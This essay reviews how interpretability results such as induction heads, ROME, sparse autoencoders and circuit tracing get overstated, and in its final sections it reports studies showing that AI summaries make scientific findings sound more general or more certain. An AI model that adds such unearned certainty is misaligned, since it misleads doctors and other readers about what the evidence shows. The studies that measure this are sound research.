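Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with three models of about three billion parameters, one standard and two with unusual ways of building up or reusing layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads reduced the loss-based score more. The split between the two measures therefore also appears in newer models.

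Other recent experiments confirm that induction heads have some effect, mostly in tasks that favor copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all of them reduced two small models to chance on artificial sequences, while a three-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports a substantial drop in a speech model's performance after removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. The overlap that Yin and Steinhardt found could explain part of that drop.

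*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that, in small open models, removing the MLP in the same layer as the top induction head hurt copying at least as much as removing the head. In one model, the effect was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head. The paper therefore claims only that induction circuits are "causally implicated".

### Does a model need induction heads to learn the rest?

Yin and Steinhardt also noticed that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. They speculated that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, induction heads could still be important for few-shot learning even if a finished model no longer relies on them.

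Şahin and colleagues tested a related idea by training two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. In one model, they ignored the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32 percent of the total, to weaken the training signal for copying. That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66 percent lower than the normal model's.

The altered model could still do few-shot learning. On 34 tasks that normally require an answer that isn't in the prompt, it scored 19.5 percent on average, compared with 20.6 percent for the normal model. Some of those tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the altered model outscored the normal one, 22.1 percent to 15.1 percent. Few-shot learning began to emerge in both models at about the same time.

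The altered model still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do entirely without them. The main comparison also uses only one training run of each kind. Still, the experiment makes it less likely that the sudden appearance of induction heads is a necessary step towards few-shot learning.

### What is left of the original claim?

The 2025 results contradict the popular version of the claim. If induction heads were the main way large models learn tasks from examples, removing them should hurt few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads. But when Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads and spared the function-vector heads, accuracy fell hardly more than it did when they removed random heads.

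In most of the models, removing induction heads raised loss, the measure in the original hypothesis, more than removing function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt think the difference between the two measures explains most of the apparent conflict with earlier work. But Olsson and colleagues claimed that induction heads might account for *most* of the fall in loss in large models, and a larger effect than one other kind of head doesn't establish that. The gap between the two kinds also shrank as models got larger. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind had no more effect on the score than removing random heads, which fits poorly with the "medium, causal" grade for small models with MLPs. The two teams used different ablation methods, so this may not be a real contradiction.

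The score is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, so it misses any head that improves predictions equally at both. In the standard model that Kapl and colleagues tested, removing function-vector heads raised the loss on later tokens more than removing induction heads did, but it lowered the score less because it also raised the loss on early tokens. Şahin and colleagues found that the sudden jump in the score disappears when they count only tokens that copying can't predict. The score therefore seems to depend largely on copying, so it isn't surprising that heads defined by copying explain much of it.

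The broader part of the hypothesis, that the same heads also do "fuzzy" matching, has weakened too. Feucht and colleagues found separate "concept induction heads" that copy whole words by meaning. Removing the concept heads from Llama-2-7b made it worse at translation, while removing the ordinary token-level heads mainly made it worse at copying nonsense. With 32 token-level heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have repeated exactly. The separation was less clear in one of the four models they tested, and some heads, like the translation head in the 2022 paper, seem to do both jobs.

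In their correction, Yin and Steinhardt wrongly describe the 2022 paper by Olsson and colleagues as a study of small attention-only models with one to three layers. The paper covered 34 models, some with MLPs and up to 40 layers, so the error makes the original evidence look narrower than it was. They also cite the paper as a source of the view that induction heads are the key to few-shot learning, although they explain elsewhere that it measured something else.

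The replacement claim is already being repeated without its qualifications. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) says that recent work "has demonstrated" that function-vector heads "are responsible for in-context learning". Yin and Steinhardt's evidence supports this for few-shot tasks, but induction heads mattered more on the loss-based score in most of their models. One of their headings, "Function vector heads drive in-context learning", also omits this distinction.

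## Have other well-known interpretability results been overstated in the same way?

Induction heads might be an unusual case, so this section compares them with four other well-known results. They concern where language models store facts, what sparse autoencoders find, how Anthropic traced computations in its model Claude, and how small networks add numbers. Other researchers have revisited all four. Most interpretability findings get much less attention, so these cases can't show how often people overstate findings in general.

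### Do language models store facts in their middle layers?

GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of the model that supply such answers. They used a kind of activation patching called causal tracing, which takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations.
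2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a saved activation at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability it brings back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs seemed to matter most at that token, where restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. For these last two figures, the researchers restored several neighboring layers at once.

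Causal tracing shows where information passes while the model runs. To find out whether the MLPs' weights store the facts, Meng and colleagues edited them. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix $W$ as a memory that takes in a vector $k_*$ for the subject and returns what the model recalls about it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that

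$$\hat{W}k_* = v_*$$

while disturbing the memory's other contents as little as possible. In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, the edited model practically always preferred the new answer to the old one. It did so for 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts too. For similar subjects that should have stayed the same, it preferred the right answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing.

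The abstract is fairly careful. It reports "evidence" that facts correspond to localized computations, and "an important role" for the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis and conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. They note that they hadn't studied logical, spatial or numerical knowledge, and that an edit works in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says about Seattle's landmarks.

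But the researchers are much firmer in one section, where they set out to confirm that facts "are indeed stored" in these MLPs and conclude that they accurately understand where and how. An author who wants to cite the stronger claim can therefore find it in the original paper.

Many did cite a strong version. Synced's *MIT, Northeastern & Technion Propose ROME for Efficient Locating and Editing* (2022), a news report, says the work "pinpoints the crucial role" of these layers. *LyapLock* (2025), a paper on editing models repeatedly, calls them "the primary storage area for factual knowledge". According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models* (2025), Meng and colleagues "showed" where a model keeps "much of the common-sense knowledge". That claim is more certain than the original and also broader, because they had tested facts such as the locations of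 landmarks.

Other authors were more careful. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), a philosophy paper, says that Meng and colleagues "suggest" this location, and calls the evidence preliminary. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes "strong empirical evidence" from several studies, but only for the claim that MLPs are "a locus" of storage, which allows for other locations.

### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

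If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how well the editing method ROME could overwrite the fact at that layer.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts traced to that layer. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

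ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7 percent probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the rest. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these wider tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

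Hase and colleagues say that causal tracing answers a different question, about where activations carry information, so their result doesn't show that the method is wrong. They also credit it with revealing the importance of the subject's last token. They explain ROME's success by saying that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so, which is close to the original conjecture about the middle layers. However, their result weakens the argument in the firmly worded section of the 2022 paper, because if an edit works at almost any layer, its success at a particular layer is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

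Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a more extreme example of this, though for truthfulness rather than stored facts. Probes had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the model Alpaca-7B as related to truthfulness. With a standard steering method, editing these heads worked much better than editing random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, the advantage largely disappeared. Edits to 16 random heads were often as good as edits to the chosen ones, and nearly as good as training all the heads. Five of 24 randomly sampled single heads also did as well, and the probes had not identified any of those five as promising.

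Some authors still treat the link between tracing and editing as undisputed. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) calls causal tracing "an effective means" of finding where a model stores facts. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents editing as something researchers can do once they have located the information. Meng and colleagues showed that people can edit facts at these layers, but the tracing result for a particular fact gives almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

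### What do the models store, and in how many places?

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raise another objection, that whatever ROME changes is too shallow to call knowledge. They argue that someone who knows that Ottawa is Canada's capital also knows that Canada's capital is Ottawa, and that someone who knows dentists treat toothaches also knows they treat tooth pain. ROME's edits failed tests of both kinds. Using a related method on another model, BERT, they also traced the grammatical distinction between singular and plural words such as "this" and "these" to just two neurons. They conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", and that the knowledge-storage account is "at best, an oversimplification".

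This objection applies more strongly to the restatements than to the original. Meng and colleagues usually wrote "factual associations", and had said that edits work in one direction. *But is it really in Rome*, a LessWrong post on the limits of ROME, gives an example. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model still completes "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum". The edit only takes effect when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues' limitations section should prepare readers for this result, which would surprise someone who had seen only the claim that "the model stores its knowledge in the middle layers".

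Where models retrieve facts also looks less clear-cut now. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied how two newer models complete prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for sets of layers that must process the name before the model can answer "German". To skip layers, they replaced the activations there with those from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need those layers to process Merkel's name.

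The paths the researchers found averaged about six steps in LLaMA 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, counting the model's initial representation of the name as a step. Some paths skipped layers. In 80.1 percent of cases for LLaMA and 82.7 percent for Qwen, the researchers also found a second path that produced the right answer. These backup paths were longer and ended much deeper in the model. In LLaMA, they ended at about layer 14 on average, compared with about layer 5 for the first paths.

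Hochman and colleagues call the idea that specific MLP layers hold the facts a "dominant folk view" and describe it as "simplistic and misleading". The term "folk view" is fair, because Meng and colleagues had proposed that information accumulates over several MLP layers. The new experiment can't rule out a special role for MLPs, because it keeps or skips whole layers, including their attention heads. It also forces the model onto backup paths, and Hochman and colleagues say they don't know whether the model uses these paths without intervention.

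Other recent work supports the original finding. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) repeated the tracing on masked diffusion models, which fill in masked words in any order rather than writing from left to right as GPT-style models do. Both kinds of model showed the strongest early effect in the early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, although the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing edits directly.

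The statement in the 2022 abstract has therefore held up well. On average, the middle MLPs do play an important role when a model recalls a fact about a named subject. The evidence doesn't support the popular version, which is that a model stores its knowledge in those layers and that tracing shows where. With induction heads, later authors had to drop the researchers' hedges to reach the popular claim, but here one section of the original paper had already dropped them.

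### Have sparse autoencoders found a model's real concepts?

The best-known work on sparse autoencoders comes from Anthropic. In their 2023 study of a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features were the model's real units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger model. One feature they found fired on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it. When the researchers set that feature to a very high value, the model described itself as the bridge.

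The researchers were open about the limits of their results. About 65 percent of the 34 million features in their largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired on a large sample of text. The model could name all of London's boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them. They also found features related to lying and to dangerous subjects, but warned against reading too much into this, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

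The *New York Times* headline, "A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious", is a reasonable summary. The *Wired* headline, "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside", is true but doesn't indicate how much of the inside was visible.

Researchers have made stronger claims about sparse autoencoders than the evidence supports, or attributed such claims to each other. Joshi and colleagues write that people often want a sparse autoencoder's features to "correspond to a unique set of concepts". They say the evidence establishes only that the features are one economical way to reconstruct the activations. Lin and Liu write that Templeton and colleagues assumed a "canonical basis", a single correct set of features. That overstates what Templeton and colleagues claimed, because they describe how features split into more specific ones as the dictionary grows.

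In 2025, Leask and colleagues tested whether there is a single correct set of features. They inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one to see which of them added information that the smaller one lacked. The figure of about a third mentioned earlier comes from this test. They also trained another autoencoder on the features themselves, which split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses, partly determines which "concepts" she finds.

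Heap and colleagues questioned how researchers decide that a feature is meaningful. A common test is to have a language model describe a feature based on texts where the feature fires, then check whether the description predicts when it fires on new texts. Heap and colleagues ran this test on untrained transformers with random weights and got scores similar to those for trained models.

Even a random network passes on information about which words it has received, so an autoencoder can find features for particular words. A high score shows that a description fits the feature, not that the model learned the concept in training or uses it. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, which identifies the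 scores as the problem. Joshi and colleagues cite the result in this narrower form, saying that such scores can be high "even on random structure".

The claim that sparse autoencoders recover a model's true and complete list of concepts was never well supported, and these tests are evidence against it. But neither test contradicts the bridge experiment, in which changing a feature changed what the model said. The evidence still supports the more modest claim that many features are understandable and some can steer a model.

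### How much of Claude's thinking did Anthropic trace?

In March 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with more interpretable components and drew graphs of how features influenced each other on a given prompt. They then checked parts of each graph by changing features in the original model.

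The most famous example in "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" is a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were already active before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. This is good evidence that the model planned its rhyme on that prompt.

The researchers wrote that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They added that even when the method worked, as in the published examples, the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The researchers had also picked the prompts, so that figure doesn't mean they understood a quarter of Claude.

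Anthropic's own announcement included the second limit, that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts. The news headlines left out both limits. VentureBeat's began "Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually 'thinks'", and *MIT Technology Review* wrote that the company "can now track the bizarre inner workings of a large language model". Both articles mentioned further down that the method reveals only part of what happens inside the model. A reader who stopped at the headline would probably think that Anthropic could explain anything Claude does.

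The headlines also refer to AI or language models in general, while Lindsey and colleagues limited their finding to the Claude model they studied. Nainani and colleagues later found that Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model from Google, improvised its rhymes on the same task without planning ahead. This result is consistent with the finding about Claude, but it shows why "language models plan their rhymes" would be an overgeneralization.

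### Modular addition

Strong wording isn't always a mistake. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers on modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. They wrote that they had "fully" reverse-engineered the algorithm the networks learned. Joshi and colleagues judged this claim too strong for the paper's methods, although other groups have replicated the findings.

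The algorithm turns addition into rotation. The network represents each number $a$ as an angle $wa$ on a circle, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It combines the angles of the two inputs $a$ and $b$, then gives each possible answer $c$ a score proportional to

$$\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The cosine is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The network adds these scores for a few values of $k$, so that wrong answers that score high on one circle score low on another. Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights as well as the activations, and removing parts of it had the effects they had predicted. Few other claims in interpretability have such thorough support.

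A few months later, in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks sometimes learn a different algorithm. They called the original method the Clock. In the new one, the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and the score becomes

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor depends on the difference between the inputs. If $a$ and $b$ are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their average is close to the center and carries little information about the answer, so the network has to rely on other values of $k$. A Clock network doesn't have this weakness. Fairly small changes in the design or the starting weights could determine which algorithm a network learned, and some networks learned neither in a pure form.

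Replication thus supported the claim to have "fully" explained the networks more than the claim to have found "the algorithm" for modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had good grounds for strong language about the networks they analyzed, but saying that neural networks in general do modular addition with the Clock extends it to networks that may not use that algorithm. However, McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are both versions of one more abstract algorithm. If so, a general claim could be right when stated at that higher level.

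### Negative findings lose their limits too

The restatements described so far mostly made interpretability sound more successful than it was. The opposite mistake is also common. Samuel Bowman called it underclaiming in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), a paper about how researchers describe the failures of language technology.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test. The average score of sixteen systems fell from 75 to 36 percent. Later authors cited this result as a limitation of language systems in general, without mentioning that the systems tested were old and that newer ones did much better. Bowman thought researchers did this partly to counter hype. He warned that it would damage their credibility and leave people unprepared for more capable systems.

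Findings about sparse autoencoders can be overstated in the same way. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes built on autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests than ordinary linear probes, especially on kinds of prompts absent from the training data. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team decided to give this research lower priority, but wrote that they did not consider sparse autoencoders useless and that the features had helped them notice flaws in their datasets.

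The task also favored ordinary probes, because the researchers had labeled examples of what they were looking for. Autoencoders are attractive mainly because they might reveal something nobody has thought to label, and this experiment didn't test that.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott cited the DeepMind decision in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) as part of their argument against trying to explain models from their smallest parts up. They had other evidence, and the success of simple probes fits the methods they prefer. But a poor result on detecting harmful requests is little evidence about circuits or mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Anyone who cites it as proof that sparse autoencoders have failed leaves out the task, the comparison and the team's own statement to the contrary.

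Lin and Liu similarly overstate the results of Leask and colleagues. They write that the idea of recovering a model's true features "fails empirically", and that without one correct set a dictionary is "arbitrary up to rotation". Yet only about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. The training formula also penalizes the sum of the features' activations, and rotating the dictionary generally changes that sum, so some dictionaries score better than others. The experiments show that the choice of features depends partly on the researcher, but not that any choice would work.

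Critics can overstate their own results as well. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) present a tool for exploring how edits affect a model. They traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 of GPT-2 XL with one prompt, and to layers 12 and 20 with two others. They found a similar shift for the Space Needle. This is a useful warning about relying on a single prompt, but in the heading they call causal tracing "a poor predictor for knowledge localization", which a handful of prompts can't establish.

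Hase and colleagues also hedge more in their discussion than in their abstract. In the abstract, they say that causal tracing does not provide "any insight" into which MLP layer to edit. In the discussion, they add that its findings have not been useless, and they warn that their results may not apply to larger models or other kinds of knowledge. A later author could easily shorten this to "causal tracing doesn't work". The survey *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) avoids that mistake by reporting that editing success was unrelated to where the model stores facts, "as measured by causal tracing". That qualifier limits the criticism to the method that Hase and colleagues tested.

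## Do language models make scientific findings sound more certain or more general?

People wrote most of the restatements discussed so far, but many readers now ask a language model to summarize a paper or simplify an abstract, and the model can change a finding too. Outright contradictions seem rare. When Jang and colleagues tested models on summaries of machine-learning papers at several lengths, the shortest versions contradicted the longer ones less than 0.4 percent of the time. But a summary can omit "may" or "in one small model" without contradicting anything, so a low contradiction rate is weak evidence that summaries preserve the strength of the original claims.

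### How ten models changed the scope of findings

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries written by ten language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek, with the original texts. Most of the summaries were of 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from *Nature*, *Science* and two similar journals. The remaining 600 summaries were of full medical articles.

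They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in each text:

- A generic conclusion describes a whole category without a number or quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense conclusion turns what happened in a study (coffee did not cause more irregular heartbeats) into something that holds generally (coffee does not cause them).
- An action-guiding conclusion recommends something, for example that heart patients should follow a Mediterranean diet.

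A text with at least one of these counted as generalized. The table gives the number of generalized texts for the 100 medical abstracts. The simple prompt asked only for a summary, and the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
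| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

In their abstract, Peters and Chin-Yee report that DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases. These figures are each model's count minus the 20 originals, ranging from 46 minus 20 for DeepSeek to 93 minus 20 for LLaMA. Nearly all the changes were toward broader claims. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 abstracts and narrowed three.

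Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the originals. That recommendation seems too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broadened 22 abstracts and narrowed only two. Such a lopsided split would very rarely occur by chance, even though the comparison was not significant in their regression.

The high rates also depend on the medical journals, whose authors usually report results in the past tense and specify who took part. In the other four journals, 88 of the 100 original abstracts were already generalized. GPT-4 Turbo raised that number only to 91, and GPT-3.5 Turbo left it at 88. The newer models summarized only medical texts. Interpretability researchers often write in the present tense ("this head copies names"), so many of their original texts would already count as generalized, and the same test would probably find fewer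 changes.

### Comparison with human summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95 percent confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

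The abstract describes this result as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio isn't a ratio of probabilities. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had been generalized, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 76 percent of the models' summaries were, which is less than twice as many. In the earlier results for LLaMA 3.3, Peters and Chin-Yee say its summaries were 39 times more likely to be generalized than the abstracts, but the share rose from 20 to 89 percent, a factor of about four and a half.

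The figure of 4.85 also averages over models with very different results. The odds ratio was about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison did not include Claude. The human writers were specialists writing for other specialists, so a university press office might well have done worse.

### Does it help to ask for accuracy?

The accuracy prompt raised the odds of a generalized conclusion to 1.9 times those with the simple prompt, though the confidence interval is wide (1.11 to 3.26). Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model to improve. A prompt telling the models to work step by step made no significant difference overall.

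Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might have backfired the way telling someone not to think of a pink elephant does, but they haven't tested the idea. The prompt also didn't mention scope, and a present-tense sentence isn't obviously inaccurate. This could explain why the instruction didn't help, but not why it made things worse.

### Is a broader sentence a mistake?

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, a blog post about the study, Grawitch objects that a summary isn't supposed to be a shortened abstract. He argues that abstracts are deliberately cautious, while readers want a summary to tell them what the findings mean. On this view, a model that writes "the intervention reduces anxiety" has drawn the inference most readers would draw anyway. Grawitch also says that researchers generalize freely in their own discussion sections, but Thelwall's ratings show weaker claims in discussions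 than in abstracts for most fields.

Grawitch is right that the study measured wording rather than truth. Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader sentences, and they acknowledge that it sometimes would, so the 26 to 73 percent range is not a rate of false statements.

But some changes are hard to defend as interpretation. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and that it had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the 26-week limit. A doctor who read only the summary could not tell that the broader recommendation came from the model and not from the researchers.

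The harm a broad sentence does depends partly on how people read it. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 findings from psychology and medicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each finding appeared as a generic ("statins reduce..."), in the past tense ("statins reduced...") or with a hedge ("statins might reduce..." or "the study suggests..."). Participants rated how widely each finding applied, from 1 (only the people studied) to 5 (all people).

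Generics scored about a third of a point higher than the other two versions. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers rated them 0.48 points lower. These modest differences suggest that specialists know to read such sentences narrowly, much as interpretability researchers may read "encodes" as "can be decoded from". Psychologists also lowered their ratings by about half a point more than laypeople did when a finding was written in the past tense. A model that changes "reduced" to "reduces" therefore removes a cue that at least some specialists use.

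The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which rated generics as 0.25 and 0.53 points more widely applicable than laypeople did. They also asked both people and models which wording would best report a significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6 percent of the people chose the bare generic, while 64 percent chose "this study suggests". DeepSeek also mostly chose "this study suggests", but ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52 percent of its runs, and one of its answers included the reason that a hedge "can dilute the message".

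The significance tests mean less for the models than for the people, because fifty runs of one model aren't equivalent to fifty independent readers. A model's answers to a questionnaire may also differ from how it summarizes papers. The ChatGPT-5 result fits the pattern in the summaries, but the DeepSeek result fits it less well.

### How to measure a change in certainty

A summary can keep a finding's scope and still make it sound more certain. In June 2026 Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied this in tasks where the meaning should stay the same. Let $c(x)$ be the certainty that text $x$ expresses. The change when a model turns the original $x_o$ into a new version $x_M$ is

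$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

Certainty distortion is the share of texts for which $\delta$ isn't zero, and the researchers also count increases and decreases separately. They have another model (GPT-5.4 mini) compare the two unlabeled versions and rate which is more confident on a five-point scale, rather than estimating $c$ for each text. The model does this twice, with the order swapped. If the two ratings identify different versions as more confident, the researchers count the pair as unchanged.

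Five invented rewrites of interpretability findings illustrate the measure. A score of 2 means the rewrite is clearly more certain than the original, and −2 means the reverse.

| Original | Rewrite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The direction may be associated with the verdict | The direction is associated with the verdict | 2 |
| The results suggest a link | The results indicate a link | 1 |
| The test shows an effect | The test suggests an effect | −1 |
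| The head might affect the output | The head could affect the output | 0 |
| Accuracy fell after ablation | Ablation lowered accuracy | 0 |

Three of the five scores aren't zero, so the distortion is 60 percent. Two of the five are increases (40 percent) and one is a decrease (20 percent). The measure ignores the size of a change, so replacing "suggest" with "indicate" counts as much as dropping "may". If only clear changes counted, the distortion would be 20 percent. The last rewrite also makes the causal claim more explicit, which this measure isn't designed to detect.

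### How often did models change the certainty?

Belem and colleagues asked five models to paraphrase 397 one-sentence findings from scientific papers, and then to rewrite each finding as a *New York Times* journalist would. In a separate test, they asked for paraphrases and one-sentence summaries of 500 abstracts and compared each claim with the matching claim in the original.

| Model | Sentence paraphrases changed | News rewrites changed | Increases per decrease, sentences | Claims from abstracts changed | Increases per decrease, abstracts |
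|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 0.9 | 15.0% | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 1.5 | 22.8% | 11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 1.7 | 24.8% | 10.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 2.0 | 18.4% | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 1.0 | 15.8% | 3.6 |

For single sentences, three of the five models made findings more certain much more often than less certain. The other two, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3, did each about equally often. On sentences from radiology reports, Llama weakened claims more often than it strengthened them, while the other four models mostly strengthened them. All five changed radiology sentences less often than scientific ones.

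Changes were rarer in the abstracts but far more lopsided. Claude Haiku 4.5 increased the certainty of a claim about eleven times as often as it reduced it. This test is closer to what people ask models to do, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers haven't checked this version of their measure against human judgments.

One paper said its studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make certain wounds regenerate. In its news rewrite, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "Scientists have discovered" that they can. Gemini and Qwen3 also wrote "discovered", but GPT-5.4 nano kept "provide evidence". The prompt asked for a journalist's style, so some change was to be expected, but that doesn't explain the changes in plain paraphrases. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI tools changed a text's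 meaning even when asked only to correct its grammar.

Language models seem most likely to make a finding sound more certain when it is cautiously worded. Belem and colleagues sorted the scientific sentences by how certain they sounded. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano strengthened at least half of the least certain quarter, while the models weakened 20 to 50 percent of the most certain quarter. Part of this is unavoidable, because a very tentative sentence can hardly become more tentative, but the imbalance between the two groups still suggests that the models tend to add confidence.

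### How reliable are these rates?

People often disagree about which of two sentences is more certain. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare 240 pairs and measured agreement of about 0.25 on a kappa-like scale, nearly as low as Wührl and colleagues found.

The model's ratings were closer to the group's average than a typical individual's were (a rank correlation of 0.47 compared with 0.34). That makes them reasonable to use for averages, but a poor way to judge whether a particular summary is overconfident. In a preliminary test on deliberately altered sentences, the model detected 99 of 100 that had been made less certain and 91 of 100 that had been made more certain.

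It was less reliable on the 100 pairs written to express equal certainty, where it reported nine increases and four decreases. These errors are too few to explain rates of 40 to 75 percent, but more of them are increases, as in the main result, so the true imbalance may be a little smaller than the reported one.

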